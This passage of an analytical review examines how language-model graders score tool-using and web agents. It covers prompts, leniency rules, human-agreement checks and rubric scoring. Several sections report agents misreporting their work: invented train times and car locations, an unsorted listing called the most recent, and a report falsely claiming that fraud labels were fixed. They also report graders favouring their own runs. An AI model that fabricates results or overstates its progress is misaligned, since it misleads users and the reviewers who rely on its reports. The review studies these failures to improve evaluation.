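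*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) used a much shorter prompt. GPT-4o reads the query, the answer and the tools' responses, then replies "Pass" or "Fail" depending on whether the answer completed the instruction. The final verdict is the majority of five such replies. The prompt has no rules for refusals, partial answers or multi-part queries.

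This omission is notable because the benchmark is about requests that agents often can't fulfil. In about a third of its 1,749 queries the user has left out a necessary detail, and in another third a necessary tool is missing. The best response to these may be to ask a question or refuse. Treviño and colleagues measure separately whether the agent recognises that something is missing, by asking it whether it has the information or tools it needs. The share of "no" and "I don't know" replies is its awareness score.

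The two scores can rank agents in opposite orders. On tasks where the missing tool did something a person couldn't easily do instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, detected the problem 85% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4o had a slightly higher pass rate, 11% compared with 9%.

People agreed with the GPT-4o grader on 83.2% of 95 answers (95% confidence interval about 74% to 89%). All 95 came from the queries where nothing was missing, so this check doesn't show how the grader treats a justified refusal.

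Another option is to give refusals their own label. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades answers to science questions against a reference answer. It uses A for correct, B for incorrect, and C for answers that are cut off, stuck in a loop or refused. When the grader gives a C, it must name the problem, and an answer that the model gives and then takes back counts as a refusal. A multi-part answer that is only partly right gets a B. SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 benchmark of short factual questions, also has a third label, "not attempted", in addition to "correct" and "incorrect".

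A label for refusals lets developers distinguish a model that declines questions it can't answer from one that guesses wrong. It works best for questions about a single fact, which the model either gives or withholds. If an agent answers two parts of a three-part request and declines the third, the label doesn't settle how to grade the response.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests graders on 516 labeled trajectories, uses the strictest of these prompts. For tasks that change files or databases, the grader may pass a run only if every required step is present, every operation is correct, the format matches exactly, and nothing is missing or added. If any requirement is unmet, "the result must be FAIL."

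The same benchmark sets different standards for other tasks. For web searches, the grader judges one item in the answer at a time and must ignore completeness. For office software, a grader that can operate the program decides whether the agent achieved the main objective, even if the run "has some issues". The variation makes sense because one wrong row can make a database unusable, but it hardly matters which menu an agent used to move a picture.

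| Prompt | What the grader reads | Refusal | Some parts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAC, in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* | Query, final answer | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| *CodeTool* | Query, final answer | Unsolved if nothing in it helps | Unsure |
| Treviño and colleagues | Query, final answer, tool responses | No rule | No rule |
| Zheng and colleagues | Question, answer, reference answer | Separate label, with the type named | Incorrect |
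| Shi and colleagues, files and databases | Task, trajectory | Fail, as an unmet requirement | Fail |

Graders can be lenient even under strict instructions. When told that any unmet requirement means failure, DeepSeek-V3.2 still passed 50% of the failed runs on file tasks and 70% of those on database tasks. GPT-5 mini, at low reasoning effort, passed 42% and 46%. These graders could read the trajectory but couldn't inspect the files or database, so they may have missed many of the faults.

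In another case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each where it was. The grader had tools to inspect the files and instructions to check every requirement. It considered the strict reading of the task, which was the correct one, but passed the run because the agent's reading was "defensible and consistent".

### One query, four answers

One example shows how much the rules can change a success rate. Suppose a user asks, "Will it rain in Lisbon on Saturday, which museum there is free that day, and is there a direct train from Porto before 9 am?" The weather and museum tools work, but the train tool always returns an error. The four answers below are invented, and the verdicts come from reading the rules rather than running a grader. The AJ-Bench verdicts apply its rule for files and databases.

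| Final answer | FAC | CodeTool | AJ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, museum and an invented train at 7:40 | Solved | Solved | Fail |
| Forecast, museum and "There are no direct trains before 9 am" | Solved | Solved | Fail |
| Forecast, museum and "I'm sorry, the train service returned an error, so I couldn't check" | Unsolved | Unsure | Fail |
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with travel plans" | Unsolved | Unsolved | Fail |
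| **Success rate** | **50%** | **62.5%** | **0%** |

CodeTool's 62.5% counts "Unsure" as half a point.

The first two agents made up their answers about the train. Neither the FAC grader nor the CodeTool grader can detect this, because their input doesn't include the error message. If the tool had worked and found no early trains, the second answer, word for word, would be correct and should pass under all three prompts.

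The third answer is the most useful to the traveller, who gets two reliable facts and knows what still needs checking, but it scores below both invented answers under FAC and CodeTool. AJ-Bench's rule rejects the invented answers, but it also gives the honest third answer the same verdict as the flat refusal. To rank the third answer first, a grader would need to see the tool outputs and have a rule that gives credit for reporting a real obstacle.

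It is also the only answer on which FAC's leniency line seems likely to matter. The apology and the missing part are both reasons to answer "Unsolved". But the agent made a genuine attempt, the information was unavailable in one sense, and the grader has been told not to be too harsh. If the grader therefore answers "Solved", FAC rises from 50% to 75% on these four answers. A stricter tone would probably not change the other three verdicts.

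### The trained grader and its human check

The developers trained their own grader to produce the published FAC scores instead of using a commercial model, because they wanted a stable grader that they could run themselves. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo use the FAC prompt to label each answer in 3,714 samples from ToolBench's training data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on those labels.

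Their training method, C-RLFT, is designed for data of mixed quality. Each example carries a tag for its source, so the trained model can later imitate a chosen source. The developers chose the GPT-4 Turbo tag. A FAC score is therefore an 8-billion-parameter model's estimate of how GPT-4 Turbo would judge the answers under this prompt. Any influence the leniency line had on GPT-4 Turbo is already in the training labels, so deleting the line at grading time might not remove it.

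To check the graders, two people labeled 77 of the samples. This table gives the share of answers on which each grader agreed with each of them:

| Grader | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The other annotator | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 82.3% |
| Trained 8B grader | 88.3% | 88.3% |

The trained grader's 88.3% is 68 of 77 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 94%. The annotators agreed with each other on 71 of 77, with an interval of 84% to 96%. The intervals overlap widely, so the sample is too small to show whether the trained grader agrees with people less often than they agree with each other.

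Because there are only two labels, the grader must have agreed with exactly one annotator on each of the six answers on which the annotators disagreed. It matched each annotator 68 times overall, so it must have agreed with each on three of those six. That leaves 65 matches on the 71 answers where the annotators agreed, or 92%. Three of the grader's nine mismatches with each annotator were therefore on answers where the annotators also disagreed with each other.

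The figures for the GPT models don't fit a sample of 77. No whole number of answers out of 77 gives 88.2%, 97.2%, 91.2%, 79.4% or 82.3%. The possible values nearest to 88.2%, for example, are 87.0% and 88.3%. Most of these figures would fit a sample of 34 or 68, but 97.2% doesn't, since 33 of 34 is 97.1%. The GPT models may have labeled a different or smaller set, or the table may contain errors. If the set had 34 answers, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the first annotator would have an interval of roughly 85% to 99%, which overlaps with the trained grader's. GPT-4 Turbo's apparent lead over the model trained to imitate it is therefore uncertain.

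With ToolBench's shorter prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had agreed with people on only 74% of answers. The new prompt's more explicit rules may well have improved grading, but the higher agreement could also come from the different set of answers or the removal of the "unsure" label. The annotators may also have followed the FAC rules themselves. In that case, higher agreement would mean that people and models apply the same rules in the same way, not that the rules identify satisfied users.

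The check has other limits:

- The 77 samples come from the 3,714 that the GPT models labeled for training, and the developers don't say whether they kept them out of the training set. If they didn't, the trained grader had already seen the answers with GPT labels attached.
- The answers come from ToolBench's training data. The grader's error rates could differ for newer agents, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.
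- The developers don't report how many of the 77 answers were solved. If half were, and the grader passed about as many as the annotators did, 88.3% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.77. If only a fifth were, kappa would be about 0.63.
- Like the earlier studies, this one doesn't separate false passes from false fails, so it can't show whether the grader is too lenient.

### Why FAC scores are higher than SoPR scores

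The developers graded the same six agents with both FAC and SoPR. For SoPR, GPT-4o applied StableToolBench's three-label prompt. Most of the published SoPR averages don't match the six subset scores they summarise, so the table also gives recalculated averages. The FAC averages are correct.

| Agent | SoPR, published | SoPR, recalculated | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA, chain of thought | 22.8% | 23.6% | 37.9% |
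| ToolLLaMA, depth-first search | 22.9% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, chain of thought | 25.9% | 27.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, depth-first search | 26.4% | 28.0% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 32.0% | 32.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o, depth-first search | 30.9% | 32.3% | 45.3% |

After the averages are recalculated, depth-first search beats chain of thought for GPT-4o under both SoPR and FAC, even if each subset is weighted by its number of queries. In the published figures, chain of thought leads by 1.1 points under SoPR and depth-first search leads by 1.0 under FAC, but that reversal comes from the faulty averages. ToolLLaMA's two methods do swap places, but the differences are about 0.4 points each way. With 765 queries, a single FAC score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so none of these differences between search methods means much.

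The gap between the two scores is far larger. With the recalculated averages, FAC is 12 to 14 points higher for every agent. The developers write that they expected FAC to be higher, but they don't say why. The leniency instruction is an obvious possible cause, but at least three other things changed along with it.

One difference is that SoPR gives half a point to an answer graded unsure, while FAC makes the grader choose between solved and unsolved. If the FAC grader marked every unsure answer as solved, the score would rise by half the share of unsure answers, so a 13-point gap would require 26% of answers to be unsure. In the StableToolBench developers' repeat runs of 2024, GPT-3.5 graded about 5% to 11% of answers unsure. At that rate, the labels would explain at most three to six points, though GPT-4o may use the unsure label more often.

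The grader model changed as well. GPT-4o produced the SoPR verdicts, and the 8B model, trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, produced the FAC verdicts. The human check suggests that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo may judge differently even under the same prompt. When the developers regraded old ToolBench runs with GPT-4o, the scores were much lower than the originals, and they suggested that GPT-4o is "much more strict" than GPT-3.5.

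Several of FAC's rules other than the leniency instruction could also raise the score. Under these rules, the grader accepts empty results, which it might have failed under the older prompt. It also assumes that the information is accurate, while the older prompt let GPT-4o fail an answer it believed was wrong. The multi-part rule should lower the score, because the older prompt didn't explicitly require every part.

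The gap between FAC and SoPR also depends on the answers being graded. In the regraded ToolBench runs, the agents had used the real services, many of which were failing. For GPT-4, FAC was about 7 points higher than SoPR with chain of thought and 8 points higher with depth-first search, but for ToolLLaMA it was only 1 to 2 points higher. One likely reason is that failing tools lead to more apologies and empty replies, which are rejected under both prompts. This leaves fewer borderline answers, where a more lenient standard could change the verdict.

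On one subset of 163 queries, ToolLLaMA's chain-of-thought score fell from 5.1% under SoPR to 0.0% under FAC, and its depth-first score fell from 7.4% to 0.0%. Greater leniency alone would not lower scores. Two scores of exactly zero on the same subset look more like missing data or a processing error than genuine rejections, especially as ToolLLaMA scored 19.0% under FAC with both methods on another subset. Still, the FAC grader might have rejected every answer, perhaps because each left part of the query unaddressed. Without this subset, ToolLLaMA's FAC scores are about 2 and 3.5 points above its SoPR scores, a much smaller gap than for the newer runs.

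The developers didn't test the effect of the leniency line, which would have required grading the same answers twice with the same model and labels, once with the line and once without it. Deleting only the capitalised words would test just the emphasis, because the rest of the prompt would still set the same low standard. Both the first condition and the leniency guideline require only a "genuine attempt", and the condition on empty results repeats the phrase.

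## Grading web agents, 2024 to 2026

A grader that reads only the final answer, like FAC's, depends on the agent's own account of the run. When an agent uses live websites, developers can also save a screenshot after each step, which the agent can't make up because it comes from the browser. A long run can produce more than a hundred screenshots, so developers have to choose which ones the grader sees. They also have to decide what the grader should do when the screenshots don't match the answer.

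### WebVoyager's rules for answers and screenshots

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a web agent and a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a reference answer that stays correct for a while. The rest ask for things like summaries or current prices, so He and colleagues graded with GPT-4V, an early model that could read images.

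The grader receives the task, the screenshots and the final answer, but not the list of actions. It explains its reasoning and then answers "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". If the instruction contains more than one task, the agent must complete all of them. In the prompt's example, an agent that locates a garage but doesn't summarise the review fails. The prompt has no leniency instruction.

If the answer contradicts a screenshot, the prompt tells the grader to trust the screenshot. If the answer contains something that no screenshot shows, the grader should "choose to believe the content". The second rule is useful when the grader sees only the last few screenshots, since the evidence may have been on an earlier page, but it also lets an agent invent details that no screenshot contradicts. The prompt also tells the grader not to make assumptions based on information missing from the screenshots,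 so it is inconsistent about unsupported claims.

He and colleagues had three people label 300 runs and agree on a final label for each. They then varied how many screenshots the grader saw:

| Screenshots | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Success rate from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% |
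| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% |

Showing the grader every screenshot instead of only the last raised the measured success rate by almost 11 points on the same runs with the same prompt. Agreement rose too, so much of the increase probably came from real successes that the last screenshot alone didn't prove.

The three people had a kappa of 0.7 with each other before discussing their labels, and He and colleagues describe the grader as on par with them. That comparison slightly favors the grader, because the grader is measured against the agreed labels, which should contain fewer mistakes than one person's.

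Across all 643 tasks, human graders judged 59.1% of the main agent's attempts successful and 40.1% of a text-only version's. GPT-4V's grades were 57.1% and 44.3%, narrowing the gap from 19 points to about 13. If the humans and GPT-4V graded the same runs, and GPT-4V had the same error rates for both agents, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 83%. GPT-4V would then agree with the human graders on 84% of the main agent's runs, close to the 85.3% that He and colleagues measured.

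GPT-4V and human graders gave the main agent similar overall scores, but they differed more on individual sites. The success rate under GPT-4V's grading was 16 points below the human rate on Coursera and 12 points above it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The scores also depended on the grader model. With the same prompt, GPT-4o scored the main agent at 63.0%, six points higher than GPT-4V did, although its agreement with human graders was almost the same (kappa 0.72). Claude 3 Opus had lower agreement (kappa 0.6) and favored its own runs. It scored an agent built on Claude 3 Opus at 61.6%, compared with 52.8% from GPT-4V and 55.4% from GPT-4o.

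### Why Browser Use scored 89% on one benchmark and 30% on another

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. In *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic reported 89.1% for his company's agent, Browser Use. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) then tested that agent and five others on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. People judged every run, and by their verdicts Browser Use succeeded on 30.0% of tasks and OpenAI's Operator, the best of the six, on 61.3%.

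The drop has several possible causes, because the agents were run on new tasks rather than having their old runs re-graded. The new tasks are harder. A simple agent that searches Google and opens one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues also told the six agents not to use Google Search and limited some of them, including Browser Use, to 25 steps.

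Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's grading method to the new runs, with GPT-4o as the grader. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 71.3% of Browser Use's runs. Even if every mismatch was a false pass, the success rate would have been 58.7%, compared with 30.0% under human grading. WebVoyager's method could therefore have nearly doubled the agent's score on these tasks, but it couldn't have raised it to 89%.

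Xue and colleagues attribute many of the false passes to invented claims in the final answers. In one run, the user wanted Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent listed cars as "near Kentwood" that were in Wisconsin and California. In another, the agent called a job listing the most recent without sorting the results by date. A screenshot of an unsorted list doesn't contradict that claim, so WebVoyager's rules allow the grader to accept it.

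The number of screenshots had also become a problem. WebVoyager's agent took at most 15 steps, and its grader did best when given every screenshot. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots, and WebVoyager's grader agreed with people less often as the runs got longer. A grader given only the final screenshot also got worse, because it missed the earlier steps.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

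Xue and colleagues' own grader, WebJudge, selects the evidence before judging it:

1. A model lists the key requirements stated in the task, such as a location or a minimum rating. It must not add any of its own. The list is a simple form of the rubrics that other graders use.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
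3. The model reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, then answers "success" or "failure".

WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues left it out because some agents don't return one and because invented claims had misled other graders. This prevents an agent from passing by falsely claiming success, but it also means WebJudge can't catch a wrong answer. If a user asks what identification to bring on a train, an agent can open the right page, report the wrong documents and still pass.

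The prompt sets strict rules for search filters. If the user wants items under $50 and the agent sets the limit at $25, the run fails, even though every item shown is cheap enough. The run also fails if the agent types all the requirements into a search box, since the results may not meet them. But an empty result is acceptable if the agent took the right steps, and a filter is unnecessary if the page already shows every item.

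With GPT-4o, WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 83.6% of runs, compared with 73.9% for WebVoyager's method. The second figure excludes one agent that returns no final answer, but WebJudge still scored nine points higher on the five agents that both methods graded. With o4-mini, a small reasoning model, the figures were 85.7% and 78.7%. WebJudge needs a separate model call for each screenshot, so Xue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to select the screenshots. This version, WebJudge-7B, reached 87.0% when o4-mini gave the verdicts.

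These figures can be split into false passes and false fails. The two kinds of error add up to the share of disagreements, and the difference between them is the gap between WebJudge's success rate and the human one. For Operator, WebJudge with GPT-4o disagreed with people on 18.2% of runs and reported a success rate 10.5 points too high, so about 14% of all runs were false passes and 4% were false fails. Averaged over the six agents, the results are:

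| WebJudge version | False passes | False fails | Leniency rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.3% | 74% | 89% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 5.3% | 9.1% | 37% | 77% | 91% |
| WebJudge-7B with o4-mini | 4.6% | 8.5% | 35% | 78% | 92% |

With the same prompt, GPT-4o graded more leniently than people did, and o4-mini graded more strictly. The average success rate across the six agents was 39% by human grades, 47% by GPT-4o's and 35% by o4-mini's. Browser Use scored 40.1% when graded by GPT-4o and 26.0% when graded by o4-mini. The two models were about equally good at telling solved tasks from unsolved ones (d′ was about 2.1 for both), so nearly all of the difference between them was in their threshold for calling a task solved.

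### Rule-based checks miss many successes

Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with human labels. The runs come from five benchmarks that have their own rule-based checks, so researchers can compare those checks with language models.

The main measure is precision, the share of passed runs that people also counted as successes. Precision matters most when developers train an agent on the passed runs, since false passes would teach it bad habits. But a check with high precision can still have low recall (also called sensitivity).

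Dividing recall by precision gives the number of passes for each real success, which shows how far the success rate will be off:

| Check | Precision | Recall | Passes per 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 58 |
| WebJudge-7B, with GPT-4o | 75.7% | 58.0% | 77 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 97 |

Two earlier language-model graders had precision of 67.6% and 69.8%. The rule-based checks had higher precision than every language model but missed 44% of the successes. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 55.1% according to human graders and 30.8% according to the rule-based checks.

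WebJudge with GPT-4o had the lowest precision in the table, but its count of successes was the closest to the true number. For every 100 real successes, it missed 29 and wrongly passed about 25 failed runs, so the errors nearly canceled. It is therefore a reasonable choice for estimating this set's overall success rate but a poor one for deciding which runs succeeded.

On WorkArena, which tests office tasks, every run the rules passed was a real success, and they found 91.9% of the successes. On AssistantBench, they found 12.5% of the successes, probably one of eight.

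On Online-Mind2Web, success rates based on o4-mini's verdicts were closer to the human ones than those based on GPT-4o's, and Xue and colleagues concluded that the gap narrows as the grading model gets better at reasoning. AgentRewardBench doesn't support this conclusion, since o4-mini's rates there were off by 10.5 points on average and GPT-4o's by 5.9.

One reason may be that Xue and colleagues changed the prompt. They describe the changes as minimal, but the new version omits the two exceptions, for empty results and for pages that already show every item. It also adds a new ground for failure, repeating actions without making progress. These changes all make the prompt stricter, which could have hurt o4-mini more because it was already strict.

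### Scores from modified graders

Browser Use's 89.1% on WebVoyager also came from a modified grader. Zunic writes that the company's prompts were "slightly different" from the originals. Browser Use says the changes were very minimal and that the grader looked at several images instead of one. In He and colleagues' tests, giving the grader more screenshots raised the success rate by up to 11 points, so this change could have affected the score considerably, though it may also have made the grading more accurate.

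The company also moved old dates into the future and listed some tasks as no longer possible. It reported results on 586 of the 643 tasks. Excluding impossible tasks is reasonable, but the score would be 81.2% if the other 57 counted as failures.

In March 2026 Browser Use reported 97% on Online-Mind2Web for a newer agent. This time the company kept all 300 tasks and published its prompts, results and verdicts, so others can regrade the runs. But the company's own grader, built on Anthropic's software for agents, produced the score, not WebJudge.

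Browser Use's grader and WebJudge apply different standards. Browser Use instructs its grader to compare the final answer with the task and accept reasonable interpretations. "Not found" can pass after a thorough search, while wrong facts and empty answers fail. An agent that finds the cheapest suitable monitor by typing every requirement into a search box could pass under these rules because its answer is right, but it would fail under WebJudge's rules because it didn't use the filters.

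The company's results chart places its 97% beside 61% for Operator, the same score human graders gave Operator in Xue and colleagues' study. Agents improved greatly between the two tests, so much of the difference is probably real. But the graders also differed, so the chart can't show how much. The OSU NLP Group, which developed the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for automatic and human evaluation.

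### What a check of 50 runs can show

Two studies from 2026 each checked their graders on 50 examples. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) used 104 tasks on live websites to study how web agents plan. Their grader, GPT-5 nano, received the agent's actions and the text of the last page, but no screenshots. They asked it whether the actions met the task requirements but gave it no rules for partial results or missing information.

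Aghzal and colleagues labeled a sample by hand and agreed with 43 of the grader's 50 final verdicts (86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 93%). They also agreed with 41 of 50 verdicts on whether the agent had completed an intermediate step (82%, with an interval of about 69% to 90%). The sample is large enough to show that the grader was usually right, but too small to show whether it was better or worse than WebJudge.

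It also isn't enough to settle close comparisons between agents. When the agents followed plans written by people, GPT-5 nano succeeded on 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. GPT-5 nano graded all three, including itself. If it favored its own runs, as Claude 3 Opus had in 2024, that could account for some of its seven-point lead over Claude Haiku 4.5. Aghzal and colleagues don't break down the seven disagreements by agent, and seven is too few to test this.

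*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) covers parallel web exploration, in which an agent collects several facts from different pages and combines them in one answer. The grader, GPT-4.1 mini, compares this answer with a reference answer and passes it only if it omits nothing and contradicts nothing in the reference. Its verdicts matched human labels on 48 of 50 answers (96%, with a confidence interval of about 87% to 99%). Access to a reference answer may explain part of this agreement.

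The sample was also lopsided, because people judged only 7 of the 50 answers correct:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 6 | 1 |
| Grader: incorrect | 1 | 42 |

A grader that rejected every answer would have agreed with people on 43 of 50, the same 86% that Aghzal and colleagues found, but GPT-4.1 mini's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83. GPT-4.1 mini rejected 42 of the 43 answers that people rejected, which gives a fairly good estimate of its specificity, with an interval of about 88% to nearly 100%.

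Sensitivity is far less certain because the estimate rests on only seven correct answers. The grader accepted six of them, which gives an interval of about 49% to 97%. This uncertainty affects the benchmark's main result. The best trained agent gave a final answer in 96.0% of runs, but the grader accepted only 33.3%. If specificity is 42 out of 43, the agent's true success rate could be from about 33% to 67% across that range of sensitivity.

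## Splitting a task into yes-or-no criteria, 2025 to 2026

WebJudge lists a task's requirements before grading, but it gives one verdict on the whole run. In several newer benchmarks, the grader marks each requirement separately. The developers write a rubric for every task, made up of short criteria that are either true or false of the agent's work. A fixed rule then combines the marks into a result.

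*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 90 of its 100 everyday tasks. In one, the user wants a restaurant for that evening and a short note naming the files behind the decision on budget and timing. The agent has 180 files to search, including an old web page that lists one restaurant as open and an email showing that a private party has booked it. The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, inspects the agent's note and marks the rubric's nine criteria one per turn, without seeing a reference answer.

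### How the marks become a result

The same marks can lead to very different results. Take the earlier query about Saturday's weather in Lisbon, a free museum and an early train from Porto, where the train tool returns an error. Suppose the rubric has four criteria: the forecast is right, the museum is free that day, the answer about the train is right, and the agent made nothing up. The first and last are critical. The first three are worth two points each and the last is worth three.

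| Final answer | All criteria must pass | Critical criteria must pass | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, museum and an invented train | Fail | Fail | 44% |
| Forecast, museum and a note that the train service returned an error | Fail | Pass | 78% |
| Flat refusal | Fail | Fail | 33% |

If every criterion must pass, the honest partial answer fails along with the refusal, as it does under FAC's rule that an answer must address every part. The partial answer passes if only the critical criteria count, but that depends on which ones the developers consider critical. A traveller who mainly needs the train would consider that criterion critical too. The weighted sum gives partial credit, but it also gives the refusal a third of the points for making nothing up. Somebody still has to choose a cut-off to turn the sum into a solved-or-unsolved verdict.

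Koc and colleagues pass an attempt only if it meets every criterion. In 828 of 846 attempts at the dinner task, the agent chose the right restaurant, but only 220 attempts (26%) passed. Another 518 failed only because the note didn't name the required files. Without that requirement, 87% would have passed. The user asked for the files, so failing these attempts is defensible, but a reader who saw only the 26% might conclude that agents usually picked the wrong restaurant.

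*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to 130 vague phone requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent has to work out the missing details from the user's history or ask for them. On average, a task has about two criteria for taking the right actions and three for making the choices the user wants. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the action criteria and 69.4% of the user-choice criteria. In the same runs, it met every criterion on only 47.7% of tasks.

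In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) grade 60 software tasks, using a median of 22 criteria per task. A task can have up to two "crux" criteria, which capture its main point, and several "critical" ones, which ruin the work if the agent misses them. An attempt passes if it meets every crux and critical criterion, regardless of how it does on the others. These two kinds make up 374 of the 1,287 criteria, or about six per task. The grader can also mark a criterion "partial", which counts as a miss when deciding whether the attempt passes.

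Heiner and colleagues also compute a partial-credit score that weights the criteria by severity, although the leaderboard reports only the pass rate. The grader isn't told which criteria are critical, so the developers can apply a different rule to the stored marks without grading again. Withholding this information may also make the marks less biased, because the grader can't tell which criterion to mark leniently so that an otherwise good attempt passes.

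In one task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problem than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because its report began with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and what it couldn't fix without the data. Under a weighted sum, Opus's extra repairs might have made up for the false claim. Heiner and colleagues designed the pass rule to prevent this, because one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest of a report.

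*SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores agents with a weighted sum of criteria. The agents review design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and the rubrics contain 1,726 points that expert reviewers raised about the real proposals. An agent is unlikely to find every point the experts did, so requiring all of them would fail almost every attempt. The criteria form a tree, and each has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 relative to its neighbours. If three neighbouring criteria have weights of 2, 1 and 3, and the agent meets only the first and third, that branch scores (2 + 3) / 6 = 0.833.

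A criterion scores 1 if the agent meets it, 0 if the agent doesn't mention the point, and −1 if the agent contradicts what the experts decided. In the example, contradicting the second criterion would lower the branch to (2 − 1 + 3) / 6 = 0.667. Without this penalty, an agent could raise its score by listing every problem it could think of. The penalty lowered Grok 4.6's score at high effort from 0.304 to 0.223. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, scored 0.447.

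### How errors on single criteria add up

Under the strictest rule, one wrong "fail" can reject a perfect answer. To see how often the grader makes such mistakes, Koc and colleagues had people mark 290 criteria without seeing the grader's marks, which produced reference labels for 278. The grader matched 89.9% of those labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75.

| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
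|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 186 | 12 | 198 |
| Grader: fail | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 202 | 76 | 278 |

People confirmed 94% of the grader's passes but only 80% of its fails. The weakest results were for safety criteria, such as not revealing private details, where people confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. Seventeen is a small sample, but the safety marks matter because in 4,560 of ShellBench's 84,600 attempts, the agent met every correctness criterion and failed only on safety.

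The grader wrongly failed 16 of the 202 criteria that people passed, or 7.9%. If it made such errors independently at that rate, an agent that did everything right on tasks with ten criteria each would have a measured success rate of only (186/202)¹⁰ = 44%.

This is only an illustration, because the sample doesn't reflect the normal mix of marks. Koc and colleagues stratified it by criterion type and by the grader's mark, which can give it more fails than an ordinary set of criteria. Suppose the grader normally passes 90% of criteria, and its passes and fails are right as often as in the sample. It would then wrongly fail only 2.3% of good criteria, but it would wrongly pass 41% of bad ones. The table shows how often an answer would pass in each case:

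| Criteria in the task | Perfect answer, sample's mix | One fault, sample's mix | Perfect answer, 90% passes | One fault, 90% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 16% | 98% | 41% |
| 5 | 66% | 11% | 89% | 37% |
| 10 | 44% | 8% | 79% | 33% |
| 13 | 34% | 6% | 74% | 31% |

The grader looks far too strict with the sample's mix of passes and fails. With 90% passes, it is still somewhat strict on perfect answers but accepts about a third of answers with one fault. The human check doesn't show which result is closer to the truth, because Koc and colleagues didn't compare the grader's whole-task grades with human ones.

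ShellBench's results suggest that the first case is too pessimistic. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 66.4% of attempts. Code grades ten of the 100 tasks, and even if the agent passed all of those, it must have passed at least about 63% of attempts at the other 90, which a language model grades. With the sample's error rates and an average of eight criteria, even a perfect agent would pass only about 52%. So either the grader wrongly fails fewer criteria than the sample suggests, or its errors cluster.

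Clustering matters because a perfect answer fails whether the grader makes one error on it or several. A grader that misreads a file may get three criteria wrong in one task and none in the next. With ten criteria and a 7.9% error rate, a perfect answer would pass 92% of the time if errors always affected all ten criteria at once, and 21% of the time if no answer ever had more than one error. The 44% figure lies between these extremes.

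### Why whole-task agreement can be higher

The human check for *iPrefBench* covered both individual criteria and whole tasks. Two annotators each marked 50 runs, and the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with them on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of task verdicts (kappa 0.94). With about five criteria per task, independent errors would have affected around 20 of the 100 runs, but the grader's verdict differed from the annotator's in only three.

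When most runs fail, most of the grader's errors on individual criteria don't change the verdict. If an agent books the wrong restaurant at the wrong time, and the grader catches the restaurant but misses the time, the run still correctly fails. The verdict is wrong only if the grader fails a criterion in a perfect run or passes every criterion that the agent missed. The seven agents succeeded on only 26% to 48% of tasks, which means many runs had a fault that, once caught, would fail them even if the grader misjudged other criteria.

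This protection weakens as agents improve, because more of their runs meet every criterion, and wrongly failing even one criterion on such a run changes the verdict. A grader that agrees with people on 97% of today's runs could therefore agree less often on a stronger agent's runs, even if its error rate per criterion stays the same.

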